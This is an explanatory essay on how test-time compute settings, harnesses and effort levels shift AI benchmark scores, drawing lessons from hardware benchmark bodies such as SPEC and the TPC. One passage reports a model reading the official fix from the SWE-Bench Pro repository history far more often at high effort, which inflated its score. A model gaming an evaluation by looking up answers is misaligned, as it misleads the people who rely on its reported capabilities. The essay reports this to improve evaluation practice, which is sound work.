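# Disclosure rules for AI evaluations run at different inference compute settings

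## What a score depends on, and who writes rules for hardware benchmarks

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, mark the results and usually publish one percentage. A fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them is called a benchmark. The score depends on the model and on how much work the evaluators let it do. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and processing each token takes computation. The computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training, is called inference compute or test-time compute. More of it often raises the score, so two groups can report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark without either having made a mistake.

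Computer makers had much the same problem in the 1980s, when each vendor measured its own machines by its own methods. They founded organisations that write run rules, which set the conditions for running a benchmark and publishing the result. Anyone deciding what a report on an AI evaluation should disclose could start with those rules, but how many of them apply depends on what happens during such an evaluation.

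### One task, from prompt to grade

A small example task is to count the ways eight dominoes can cover a 4-by-4 board. The answer is 36. This would be easy for current models, but a hard task goes through the same stages.

The evaluator first puts the question in a prompt that says how to reason and what form the answer should take. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compares four public code libraries for GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice science questions. Each library uses a different prompt. Their default temperatures, which set how much chance enters into the choice of each token, range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one open model, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, that difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

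Next the model reasons, writing tokens on the way to its answer. Many providers offer effort levels, named settings such as low or high that control how long the model does this. The evaluator can separately set a token budget, the most tokens the model may use on one task before the run stops. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran six models at high effort with at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per call and a total budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. A setting can also fail silently. Epoch AI reached one open model through a reseller and found that one of the hosting companies never received the effort setting, so all three levels performed the same.

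For the domino problem, a model might write and run a short program that counts the coverings. Whether it can do so depends on the harness (often called a "scaffold"), the software around the model that supplies prompts and tools, handles memory and decides when to retry or stop. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, much more than it saw from rewording a multiple-choice prompt. Some evaluators cap time or turns instead of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues report that published runs of TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, stop after 3.3 hours at most, and that runs of the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro stop after 250 turns. A time limit makes the score depend partly on the speed of the provider's servers. The score can also depend on how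 much memory the machine running the tools has, because, as Anthropic explains, a momentary spike in memory use can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

Suppose the model now submits 34. Under strict rules, it has failed. McFadyen and colleagues instead allowed up to 999 submissions within a run, and told the model either whether each answer was right or only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many subjects, resubmission added 25.2 percentage points with feedback on correctness and 9.3 without it. That feedback is realistic for a programmer with a test suite, but much less so for someone asking a question nobody has answered. A resubmission happens within a run, while a new attempt is a separate, independent run, so the word "tries" in a report could mean either.

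Grading the domino answer takes one line of code. For free-text answers, evaluators often use a second model as judge, and the choice of judge can also change the score. So can the choice of which submission to count. McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its submissions was right. When they counted only the first or the last submission in runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most of their benchmarks. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

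Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that an evaluation measures the whole inference system, which includes the model, prompt, sampling, stopping rule, judge and budget. This seems right, but it is awkward because most readers of a score want to know about the model.

### One long run or many separate ones

Evaluators can spend extra test-time compute in two basic ways. They can let the model reason for longer in a single run, checking and revising its work (serial compute), or they can run it several times independently and then combine the answers (parallel compute).

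Suppose five separate runs at the domino problem return 34, 34, 36, 34 and 30, where 36 is correct. A majority vote picks 34 and fails, while a reliable checker picks 36 and succeeds. An evaluator who reports pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts is correct, also counts the problem as solved, without having to explain how a user would know which answer to trust. The average score over the five runs is 20%. The same five transcripts can therefore support a score of 0, 20 or 100%, depending on the rule for combining them. A single run with five times the budget might reach 34, check it by writing the counting program and end at 36, or it might still return 34.

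A single run has no competing line of reasoning, as Hariri and colleagues point out, so it can recover from an early misconception only by correcting itself. Separate runs explore more widely, but an imperfect checker has more chances to accept a wrong answer as the number of candidates grows. Some systems combine the two approaches and prune unfinished lines of reasoning.

To compare them fairly, McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed total of *B* tokens equally among *k* runs, giving each run *B*/*k* tokens. They then compared one run with ten, by pass@k, at the largest budget for each benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam the average score rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6) did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Ten runs overtook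 one at roughly 219,000 total tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath, presumably because a tenth of a smaller budget was too little to make progress on a hard proof or calculation. The FrontierMath figures rest on twelve problems, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The gap on Humanity's Last Exam is harder to dismiss, though pass@k favours multiple runs by assuming that somebody can recognise the right answer. A report that gives only the total number of tokens would omit how they were divided, which changed the average score on Humanity's Last Exam by 19 points.

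### SPEC, the TPC and MLCommons

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a non-profit body that, by its own account, began with a handful of workstation vendors in 1988. It now has more than 120 members, including hardware and software companies, universities and government agencies. SPEC's history quotes its co-founder John Mashey, who said it was founded because engineers were tired of "dumb benchmarks". *Emerging trends* (Church and Alonso, 2024) retells a longer version from a talk by Mashey. Marketing staff kept asking engineers for an extra processor instruction that would speed up Dhrystone, a tiny test program of little relevance to real work. The owner of a Silicon Valley bar told the complainers to come up with something better, and they met in his bar to do it. When they compared notes, they found that they had been using several of the same test programs with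 different inputs, roughly as GPQA-Diamond is now run with different prompts. SPEC released its first suite, of ten programs, in 1989.

Its best-known product measures how fast a computer's processor, memory and compiler handle demanding programs. (A compiler translates source code into instructions for the processor.) In the current suite, CPU 2026, a speed score is a reference machine's running time divided by the tested machine's. In an example from SPEC, the reference machine takes 37,556 seconds to run a program that plays the board game Othello and the tested machine takes about 2,956, for a score of 12.70. The suite also checks the programs' output. Vendors may publish a base result, which has stricter limits on compiler settings, and a peak result, which allows more tuning.

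The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) sets tests that measure how many business transactions a whole database system completes in a given time, and at what price. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) traces its history to TP1, a test of cash-machine transactions that vendors quoted freely in the mid-1980s. TP1 was loosely defined, left out the network and the users, and had no one supervising it. In 1985 the database researcher Jim Gray and 24 colleagues anonymously published a stricter test, DebitCredit, which included both the network and the users and required a price for the full system. The specification was good, but no body enforced it, and vendors' claims got worse as they adopted the test and often dropped the requirements that hurt their numbers. On 10 August 1988 the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the TPC. Its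 first benchmark, in 1989, required vendors to publish a full disclosure report, which describes the tested system and its run in enough detail for others to compare results and repeat the test. Twenty years after its founding, the TPC had 25 member companies, mostly major system and software vendors.

MLCommons is the youngest of these organisations and the closest to AI. According to its *Our Five Key Principles*, engineers and researchers from Baidu, Google, Harvard, Stanford and Berkeley first met in February 2018 and launched the MLPerf Training benchmark that May. The consortium followed in December 2020 and has more than 125 members and affiliates, from chip companies to academics. The founders took the older bodies as their model. Cliff Young, a Google engineer who worked on MLPerf, wrote on the blog of SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, that the history of SPEC and the TPC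 was a guide. He complained that "ResNet-50", an image-recognition model commonly used for comparisons, was not a full specification, so two companies could quote it while running different things. MLPerf mostly measures speed, but Google's *From MLPerf to MLCommons* (2020) announced that the consortium would also measure accuracy. In 2023 MLCommons set up a group to develop safety benchmarks.

### Why vendors tune

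Vendors commonly run these benchmarks on their own products, and they have a strong reason to want high scores because, according to the TPC, buyers compare the results when they purchase systems. A company could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars on TPC tests, by Shanley's account, and would be unlikely to do so unless it hoped to beat its competitors.

The top score on the TPC's first benchmark rose from 33 transactions per second to 3,692, a factor of about 111. Shanley gives four causes. Hardware and software improved, and vendors fixed performance faults that the benchmark had exposed; customers gained from both. But the earliest results came from barely optimised systems, and vendors learned from one another how best to run the test. These last two causes raised the score without making anyone's new database faster, and the published score reflects all four.

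Vendors can present results selectively without any tuning. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026), a company post from November 2026, announced that NVIDIA had won every MLPerf Training benchmark. The same post notes that NVIDIA's was the only platform with results on all of them, so every rival had skipped at least one. After the April round of MLPerf's inference tests, The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) reported that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel each claimed top spots with different configurations, models and scenarios.

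An AI developer that tests its own model is in the same position, with more settings to choose from. It can pick the effort level, the harness and the number of attempts after seeing how each affects the score. Even so, when Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its independent runs, it found that most agreed closely and that systematic overstatement was rare. This is good evidence about GPQA, where the evaluator sets little beyond a prompt and a few sampling parameters, but weaker evidence about tasks with tools and long runs, where the choice of harness matters much more.

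SPEC lets vendors test themselves under rules that their competitors help to write. Church and Alonso report that when a journalist asked whether SPEC had put foxes in charge of the henhouse, Mashey replied that nobody is better than a fox at stopping the other foxes.

### How far the comparison goes

Church and Alonso argue for learning from SPEC. They liken a large AI model to a general-purpose processor, because its maker cannot know what customers will use it for, and they liken writing a prompt to programming the chip. Mashey had looked at SuperGLUE, a set of language tests then in wide use, and thought that one leading system's paper read like a vendor's performance brief from the 1980s. Its headline average mixed different units of measurement and put machines ahead of humans, but the lead disappeared when Mashey dropped one outlying task. Church and Alonso want benchmarkers to document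 configurations and prompts in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the result.

They also want simplicity, and here the two fields differ. Computer buyers wanted one credible number, and even the two that SPEC first proposed proved too complicated. McFadyen and colleagues recommend almost the opposite for AI, with scores reported across a range of test-time compute. The difference comes from what each kind of test measures. In a SPEC run, the program and its inputs fix the work, and the correct output is known in advance within some tolerance. A slow machine produces the same output as a fast one but takes longer, so the output must be correct for the run to count, and the score measures time. In an AI evaluation, the score measures correctness, and a model that stops early may score 34 where a longer run would have scored 36.

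MLPerf Training falls between SPEC's benchmarks and AI evaluations, since it fixes a target accuracy and measures how long a system takes to train a model that reaches it. AI evaluators do the reverse. They limit inference compute, often without stating the limit, and measure accuracy. SPEC's requirement that testers publish their settings carries over easily to AI evaluations. But SPEC never had to decide how much work a machine should do before the tester looks at its answer, and an AI evaluator must decide that before testing starts.

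## Measuring how far the score moves with the compute allowed

An evaluator can measure a model's score at several compute budgets instead of relying on one. Plotting the scores against test-time compute gives a capability curve, which shows how much the choice of budget affects the result. Hariri and colleagues define the curve as the average score a procedure achieves at each budget, and note that it does not have to rise as the budget increases.

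They call serial compute sequential scaling and parallel compute leaf-level scaling (the possible answers are pictured as the leaves of a tree). Their third type, prefix-level scaling, scores unfinished lines of reasoning, continues the promising ones and drops the rest. If it drops every line that led to the right answer, more compute will not recover that answer. A flat curve for one kind of scaling is weak evidence about the others, so a report should say which kind its curve describes.

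### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues plotted sequential scaling curves for 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They used seven benchmarks, though only GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 have results on all seven. They tested six models on the five main benchmarks: FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. For the other two, both on cybersecurity, they reused results that the institute had collected earlier under nearly the same conditions. Those results cover ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a security flaw to find a hidden string, and five models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

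All the main runs used one simple harness. Each model made five attempts at every task with feedback on correctness and five without, except in the cybersecurity runs, which always had feedback. The token budget covered everything the model read and wrote, including its reasoning. Each attempt was allowed 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, 10 million on TerminalBench, FrontierMath and HealthBench, 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, 50 million on the capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones. These budgets far exceed a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the harness replaced earlier turns with a summary whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens.

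Drawing the curve did not require a new run for each budget. The researchers noted the token count κ at which each run first reached its best score *s*. The run counts as zero below κ and as *s* from there on, and the curve is the average over all *N* runs:

S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals 1 if run *i* had reached its best score by *t* tokens, and 0 otherwise. If one run solves its task at 400,000 tokens, another at 3 million and a third never does, the curve is at 33% at 1 million tokens and 67% at 5 million. This method saves a lot of money, but its curves can never fall, because a run keeps its best score even if the model later abandons the right answer. The curves can therefore show that extra compute failed to help, but not that it did harm.

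The table gives the average rise in score from a typical published budget to the study's cap. The last column is a rough calculation that divides that rise by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
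| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The two large gains have error ranges almost as large as the gains. Since the curves cannot fall, a positive average was to be expected, but its size remains uncertain. The averages cover six models of different ages, and FrontierMath had only twelve problems, so neither figure is much help in predicting how much a particular model would gain.

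TerminalBench scores rose only slightly between the typical budget and the cap, but the cap was just 1.4 times the typical budget. Per tenfold increase in budget, they rose faster than scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench were nearly flat by both measures.

### Why one study yields both 25% and almost nothing

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also described this work in a blog post, *More compute, more capability*, whose figures appear to contradict the paper's. The post reports that larger budgets raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, while the paper reports gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same benchmarks.

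The post's figures measure the improvement from 1 million to 10 million tokens, while the paper's start at 7.3 million for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the improvement evidently comes before the paper's starting points.

The paper's starting points are estimates converted from the published limits on time or turns. McFadyen and colleagues checked how many tokens the models in their own runs had used by the point where each published limit would have stopped them. This gave a range of 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. They measured the gain from the upper end of each range, which favors existing practice because it makes the gain smaller. The median time limit on TerminalBench is only 15 minutes, so on most tasks an ordinary run probably stops nearer the lower figure. The blog's starting point may be better for estimating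 what TerminalBench leaderboards miss.

The post does not say whether its 25% means percentage points or a relative increase. A reported gain needs a unit and both budgets.

### When a score is only a lower bound

If the curve is still rising where the evaluation stops, the model would probably have scored higher with more compute. To measure this, McFadyen and colleagues take the score at the cap, subtract the score at half the cap, and convert the difference into a rate per tenfold increase:

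g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

The divisor is about 0.301 because a doubling is about three-tenths of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a model scores 52% at 5 million tokens and 55% at its cap of 10 million. Then g is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase, and the 55% is a lower bound on what the model can do with this harness. Extending the line to 100 million tokens would give 65%, which is likely too high. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that they kept improving, but that each further increase in tokens eventually helped less.

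The paper describes growth of less than 1 point per tenfold increase in compute as weak. By that convention, all six models were still improving at the cap on TerminalBench, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks and three of five on The Last Ones. All six had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. Two models levelled off on The Last Ones for what were probably opposite reasons: Sonnet 4.5 couldn't complete the remaining steps, while the much newer Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

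The 1-point threshold is very sensitive for benchmarks of this size. With 100 tasks and five attempts each, every successful run adds 0.2 points, so two late successes among 500 runs are enough to count as continued growth. On the twelve FrontierMath problems, a single late success among 60 runs gives a g of 5.5. The measure usefully describes the end of the curve, but it needs an error range before anyone can treat it as a test of continued growth.

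### How a fixed budget can hide progress

A newer model can beat an older one by solving tasks the older one could not solve, by solving the same tasks more often, or by solving them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. They count a task as within reach if at least two independent runs solve it, which excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a solution takes.

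Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. The fitted chance that a model could reach a task of average difficulty was higher for the newest model than for the oldest by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 25 on TerminalBench and under 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the capture-the-flag tasks and two-thirds as many on TerminalBench, but showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

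Newer models also solve harder tasks, which tend to take more tokens, and this could distort the efficiency comparison. The researchers therefore repeated it using only tasks that every model could solve. The saving on the capture-the-flag tasks shrank from about 75% to 60%, but there was still a saving on all four benchmarks where they had originally found one.

A low token cap particularly hides improvement on the tasks that need the most work, because it stops models before they can finish them. AISI reports that about 8% of its capture-the-flag tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and that no model completed The Last Ones on less than 30 million. Suppose an older model scores 40% at 1 million tokens and 45% at 10 million, while its successor scores 44% and 65%. An evaluator would measure 4 points of progress at 1 million tokens and 20 points at 10 million.

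AISI concludes that newer models gain more from extra compute, but its paper supports this for only half of its benchmarks. On the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in compute once they had begun to solve tasks. Release date made little difference on the other three benchmarks. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

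### Where more compute fails to help

Results are more mixed when evaluators vary test-time compute through a provider's effort levels. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a November test of agents as office colleagues, found that going from low to the highest effort raised the pass rate by 26.3 points for Opus 5.5 and 13.5 points for GPT-6.2 Astra. It reports gains for only these two models. Results may vary partly because an effort label means different things for different models. The models whose reasoning grew most also gained most, and the largest increase in reasoning tokens was nearly 57-fold.

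In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The models were Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and o4-mini, so this is thin evidence about current ones. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), Sun, Kwon and colleagues ran eight models at several effort levels on four benchmarks. On TerminalBench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort. It lost eight tasks and gained five, a difference that chance could easily produce when each task is run once. A follow-up with four runs per task found such reversals at about the rate that chance predicts. The study does not establish that higher effort made the models worse, but it does show that a net change in score can hide losses on individual tasks. For example, when the model Inkling went from low to medium effort on GPQA-Diamond, it solved 21 new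 questions and lost 5, for a net gain of 16.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that extra compute can lower accuracy. They started a fresh run for each budget, and the harness prompted the agent to continue whenever it tried to finish early. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and for some agents it fell from the start. Individual tasks switched between solved and unsolved as the budget grew. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the accumulated text interfering with the agent's original reasoning and partly to ordinary variation between runs.

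Their results differ from those of McFadyen and colleagues for several reasons. A curve that keeps credit for the best answer cannot fall. The budgets were also much smaller, with a worked example running from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens of accumulated text, and the models were from 2025. Forcing an agent to continue when it would otherwise stop is an unusual way to use it. However, having the agent summarise its progress did not remove the plateau in the two models where the researchers tried it, so text length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

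Longer reasoning is also associated with models abandoning correct answers, according to *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), which tracked answers that flipped as reasoning grew longer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes this harmful overthinking from verbose reasoning that wastes tokens but doesn't change the answer. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning, peaks and then declines. It also notes that wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning than right ones. This correlation is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, since hard questions make both more likely.

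Leaf-level scaling can lower accuracy when the selection rule is bad. Hariri and colleagues collected 80 answers per question from one model and picked the answer whose tokens were, on average, most probable under the model. Accuracy fell from 75.6% with one answer to 65.8% with 80, even though the 80 answers included at least one correct answer for 91.7% of the questions.

The effect also depends on the kind of task. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of offensive security tasks, but did not meaningfully improve results on BOTS v1, a defensive one. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), higher effort clearly changed how many resources agents used but improved performance on only some metrics. AISI suggests that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by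 running code, and least where feedback is weak or absent. This fits the flat curve on HealthBench, where the models had no tools, but nobody has yet tested the explanation on enough kinds of task for it to be reliable.

### Curves that mislead

A curve of score against token budget can flatten because a different limit stopped the model. Suppose an agent reaches its limit of 100 turns after using 2 million tokens. Raising its token budget from 5 million to 50 million then has no effect on its score, and the flat curve looks like a plateau in capability. Time limits can have the same effect.

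The largest flat stretch in the study by McFadyen and colleagues needs scrutiny because their harness ended a run when a separate model judged that three or more consecutive submissions gave the same answer. Without feedback, this rule ended every HealthBench run, 98% of those on Humanity's Last Exam, 94% on FrontierMath and 92% on SWE-Bench Pro. Those HealthBench runs all stopped well short of 10 million tokens, so the flat line from there on doesn't measure what more work would achieve. On TerminalBench, by contrast, 34% of the runs without feedback used up their tokens, which fits the finding that scores there were still rising.

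A cap can also distort a comparison between effort levels. Hariri and colleagues ran the open model gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics with the same cap of 81,920 tokens at every level. At high effort, 16% of responses hit the cap, compared with none at low effort. The high-effort score therefore reflects the cap as well as the extra reasoning.

Some tests leave no room for improvement. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) tested Opus 5 at five effort levels on two software tasks, and the model's scores did not change. The researchers had chosen one task because the model seemed to be missing 2 of 31 operations, but faults in their own checking program had caused both misses. After they fixed the program, the model scored 31 out of 31 at every effort level.

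A score may level off under one method of using tokens but keep rising under another. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared several methods on 15 hard coding tasks using an older model, Sonnet 4. With 1,000 tokens, choosing the best of several separate answers solved 80% of the tasks, while a loop that revised one answer after feedback solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the loop solved 93% and choosing among separate answers solved 78%. Testing at only one of these budgets would not have shown that the better method depended on the budget.

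A score that rises with compute can also be misleading. In the original SWE-Bench Pro environment, the code repository's history can contain the official fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59%, so some of the apparent gain from extra compute had come from looking up the answer.

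Finally, a plot with one point per model doesn't show how each model's score changes with compute. On the circuit-design benchmark *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task and GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. We can't tell from these results whether either model would do better with a larger budget.

### Sweep, count, test

The evaluator first varies the token budget while holding the model, harness, effort level and all other limits fixed. Budgets that roughly double at each step, up to the largest feasible one, suit the logarithmic scale of these curves. The evaluator can compute scores at smaller budgets from completed longer runs, as *Beyond Success Rate* did, but only if the model's behavior does not depend on its budget. If the harness shows the model how many tokens remain, or if the evaluation tests whether working longer makes answers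 worse, each budget needs fresh runs scored on the model's final answer.

The next step is to count how the runs ended at each budget, separating answers the model chose to submit from runs stopped by the token cap, a turn or time limit, an automatic stopping rule or a technical failure. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) does part of this by separating runs that reached its limit of 100 actions from runs in which the agent quit. If many unsolved runs ended at the token cap, the model might solve some of those tasks with a larger budget. If they ended at a turn limit, the evaluator should raise that limit before drawing any conclusion about the effect of the token budget.

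The last step is to test for a plateau, using the method of Li and colleagues, which includes the error range that g lacks. For each task, the evaluator subtracts the score at one budget from the score at the next, then averages the differences across tasks. The evaluator resamples the tasks many times to estimate how much that average varies by chance, and subtracts 1.645 standard deviations from the average to get a lower confidence bound, with a correction if the tasks are a sample from a larger set. The plateau begins at the budget after which no increase in budget produces a gain with a lower bound above zero. For the model Qwen3-235B on search tasks, the gains up to 112,000 tokens passed this test, but the gain from 112,000 to 128,000 did not.

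This rule also has a weakness, because almost any small test will show a plateau under it. Suppose the earlier rise from 52% to 55% came from 100 tasks with one fresh run at each budget, and that five tasks went from failure to success and two from success to failure. The average gain is 3 points, with a 90% interval from about −1.3 to 7.3. This would count as a plateau under Li and colleagues' rule, while g would show growth of 10 points per tenfold increase. So few runs support neither conclusion. An evaluator should claim a plateau only if the upper end of the interval is also too small to matter, and should otherwise run more tasks or leave the question open.

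AISI is working on a related standard, a "minimum informative budget", which it would set by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising. Until such a standard exists, the report on this example could give the model's scores of 55% at 10 million tokens and 52% at 5 million, the interval for the gain, and the number of runs the cap cut off. It should call the 55% a lower bound, since the test was too small to show that the curve had levelled off.

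## Stating exactly which system was tested

Someone repeating a test needs to know more than its score and token budget. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. It attributed the gap to different settings but had trouble identifying them, because evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature. Gaps this large are unusual on GPQA-Diamond, but a test in which the model uses tools has many more settings to report.

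### Whole systems and parts that customers can order

Under the rules for CPU 2026, a published result is a claim that others can get the same performance. SPEC therefore accepts results for whole systems but not for chips alone, and each result may cover only one system. A chip supplier that tests its processor in a home-built machine must publish a parts list that would let a reader build the same machine.

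SPEC requires testers to list components by the names customers would use to order them, and all components must be generally available within three months of the result's first publication. Testers may use pre-release software if the supplier has committed its performance features to the final product. SPEC suggests getting a memo from the compiler's project leader to confirm that commitment. A result becomes non-compliant if availability slips past three months. It also becomes non-compliant if the tester learns that the finished system will perform more than 1.75% worse overall, and the tester must then republish. For systems already on sale, SPEC only encourages republishing.

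Testers are also responsible for settings they did not choose. In an example from the rules, a company's standard installation script for test machines makes 73 documented customisations and 278 undocumented ones, 34 of which nobody remembers. Seventeen of the customisations affect performance, including four of the forgotten ones. Using the script would require the tester to find and document all 17, so the tester instead installs from the media that customers receive.

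Similarly, a harness that an AI team has built up over several years could easily contain a retry rule or system prompt line that its current users have never noticed. The nearest equivalent to customer media is a public harness with its default settings.

SPEC does not require testers to report every detail. For example, a tester may omit a choice of memory configuration if they have evidence that it doesn't affect performance. tairc, in *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims*, proposes a similar rule for AI, that a report should include a detail if a reasonable reader could reach a different conclusion without it. Applying this rule requires some knowledge of which details affect scores, and measurements now exist for several of them.

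### The model and the route to it

A model's name is often too vague to identify it. Some providers offer dated snapshots, but the default snapshot of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is called "gpt-6-astra", with no date. A report on such a model should give the full identifier and the dates of the runs. It should also state that no dated snapshot was available, to warn readers that a later run may behave differently. For an open model, tairc would add the exact revision of the weights, any compression applied to them and the software that ran them. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that evaluate language models and found that only 18.4% of those they could read in full gave the date of the evaluation.

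An open model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts and found that every model's score varied by host. Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, some returned empty or truncated answers, and some enforced a lower output limit than they advertised. If a request still failed after three retries, Epoch AI marked the answer wrong. That makes sense in a test of hosts, but in a test of models it would lower a model's score because of its host's errors.

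The programming interface also affects scores. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's estimate that using its Responses interface improves results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. It also cites a 23-point difference that the developer MiniMax found between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, where a second model plays the user. Both companies have a reason to promote their own interfaces. Even so, the 23-point difference is larger than any harness effect Epoch AI reports.

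Safeguards can even change which model answers. Anthropic ships Opus 5 with classifiers that can refuse cybersecurity requests, and developers can have the older Opus 4.8 handle the refused requests automatically. A cybersecurity score obtained this way would reflect both models. Refusals also affect general coding tests such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, where they account for many of the remaining errors and led the maintainers to remove two tasks. A report should state which safeguards were on, whether a second model could step in and how many tasks ended in a refusal. If the model's developer switched safeguards off for the test, the score describes a system that ordinary customers may not be able to use.

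### What "high" effort means

Each company defines its own effort levels, even though they look like a common scale. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* likewise describes its levels as relative guidelines. Anthropic's setting affects everything Claude writes, so lower effort also means fewer and shorter tool calls. xAI's setting usually controls how deeply its Grok models reason, but for grok-4.20-multi-agent it controls how many agents work on a request. OpenAI has a separate "pro" mode that does more work at any given effort level, so "GPT-5.6 at high effort" could describe the model with or without pro mode.

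The table shows the levels and defaults that these companies documented in late 2026, with Google's taken from Google Cloud.

| Company | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high on most models, medium on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |
| OpenAI | from none to max, depending on the model | medium on several recent models |
| Google | minimal, low, medium, high, depending on the model | minimal on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, medium on 3.7 Flash, high on 3.1 Pro preview |
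| xAI (Grok 4.7) | low, medium, high, xhigh | high |

An evaluator who leaves out the effort setting gets the default, which can change between models. The same script would run Opus 5 at high effort and Opus 5.5 at medium, which could understate the newer model's improvement. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* documents a bigger change. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 defaulted to medium, while GPT-5.1 defaulted to no reasoning. Setting the level explicitly does not fully solve the problem, because Anthropic recalibrated the levels for Sonnet 5.5, so each produces a different amount of thinking than it did on Sonnet 5. Many papers omit more basic information. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on or off.

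Evaluation software can also translate effort settings. Inspect, a tool from UK AISI, converts a single effort setting into each provider's own levels. If an evaluator asks for max effort on Grok 4.5, Inspect sends xhigh, which that model treats as high. The evaluator's configuration would then show "max" for a run at high effort.

Evaluators can no longer report some settings as a single value. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, and explains how to change the effort level partway through a conversation. Evaluators could list temperature as "not adjustable" and give the effort level for each stage of the run. They should also state whether they chose the level or accepted the default, and how many tokens the model used per task. The token count gives readers at least some idea of how much work the model did.

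### Harness, tools and context

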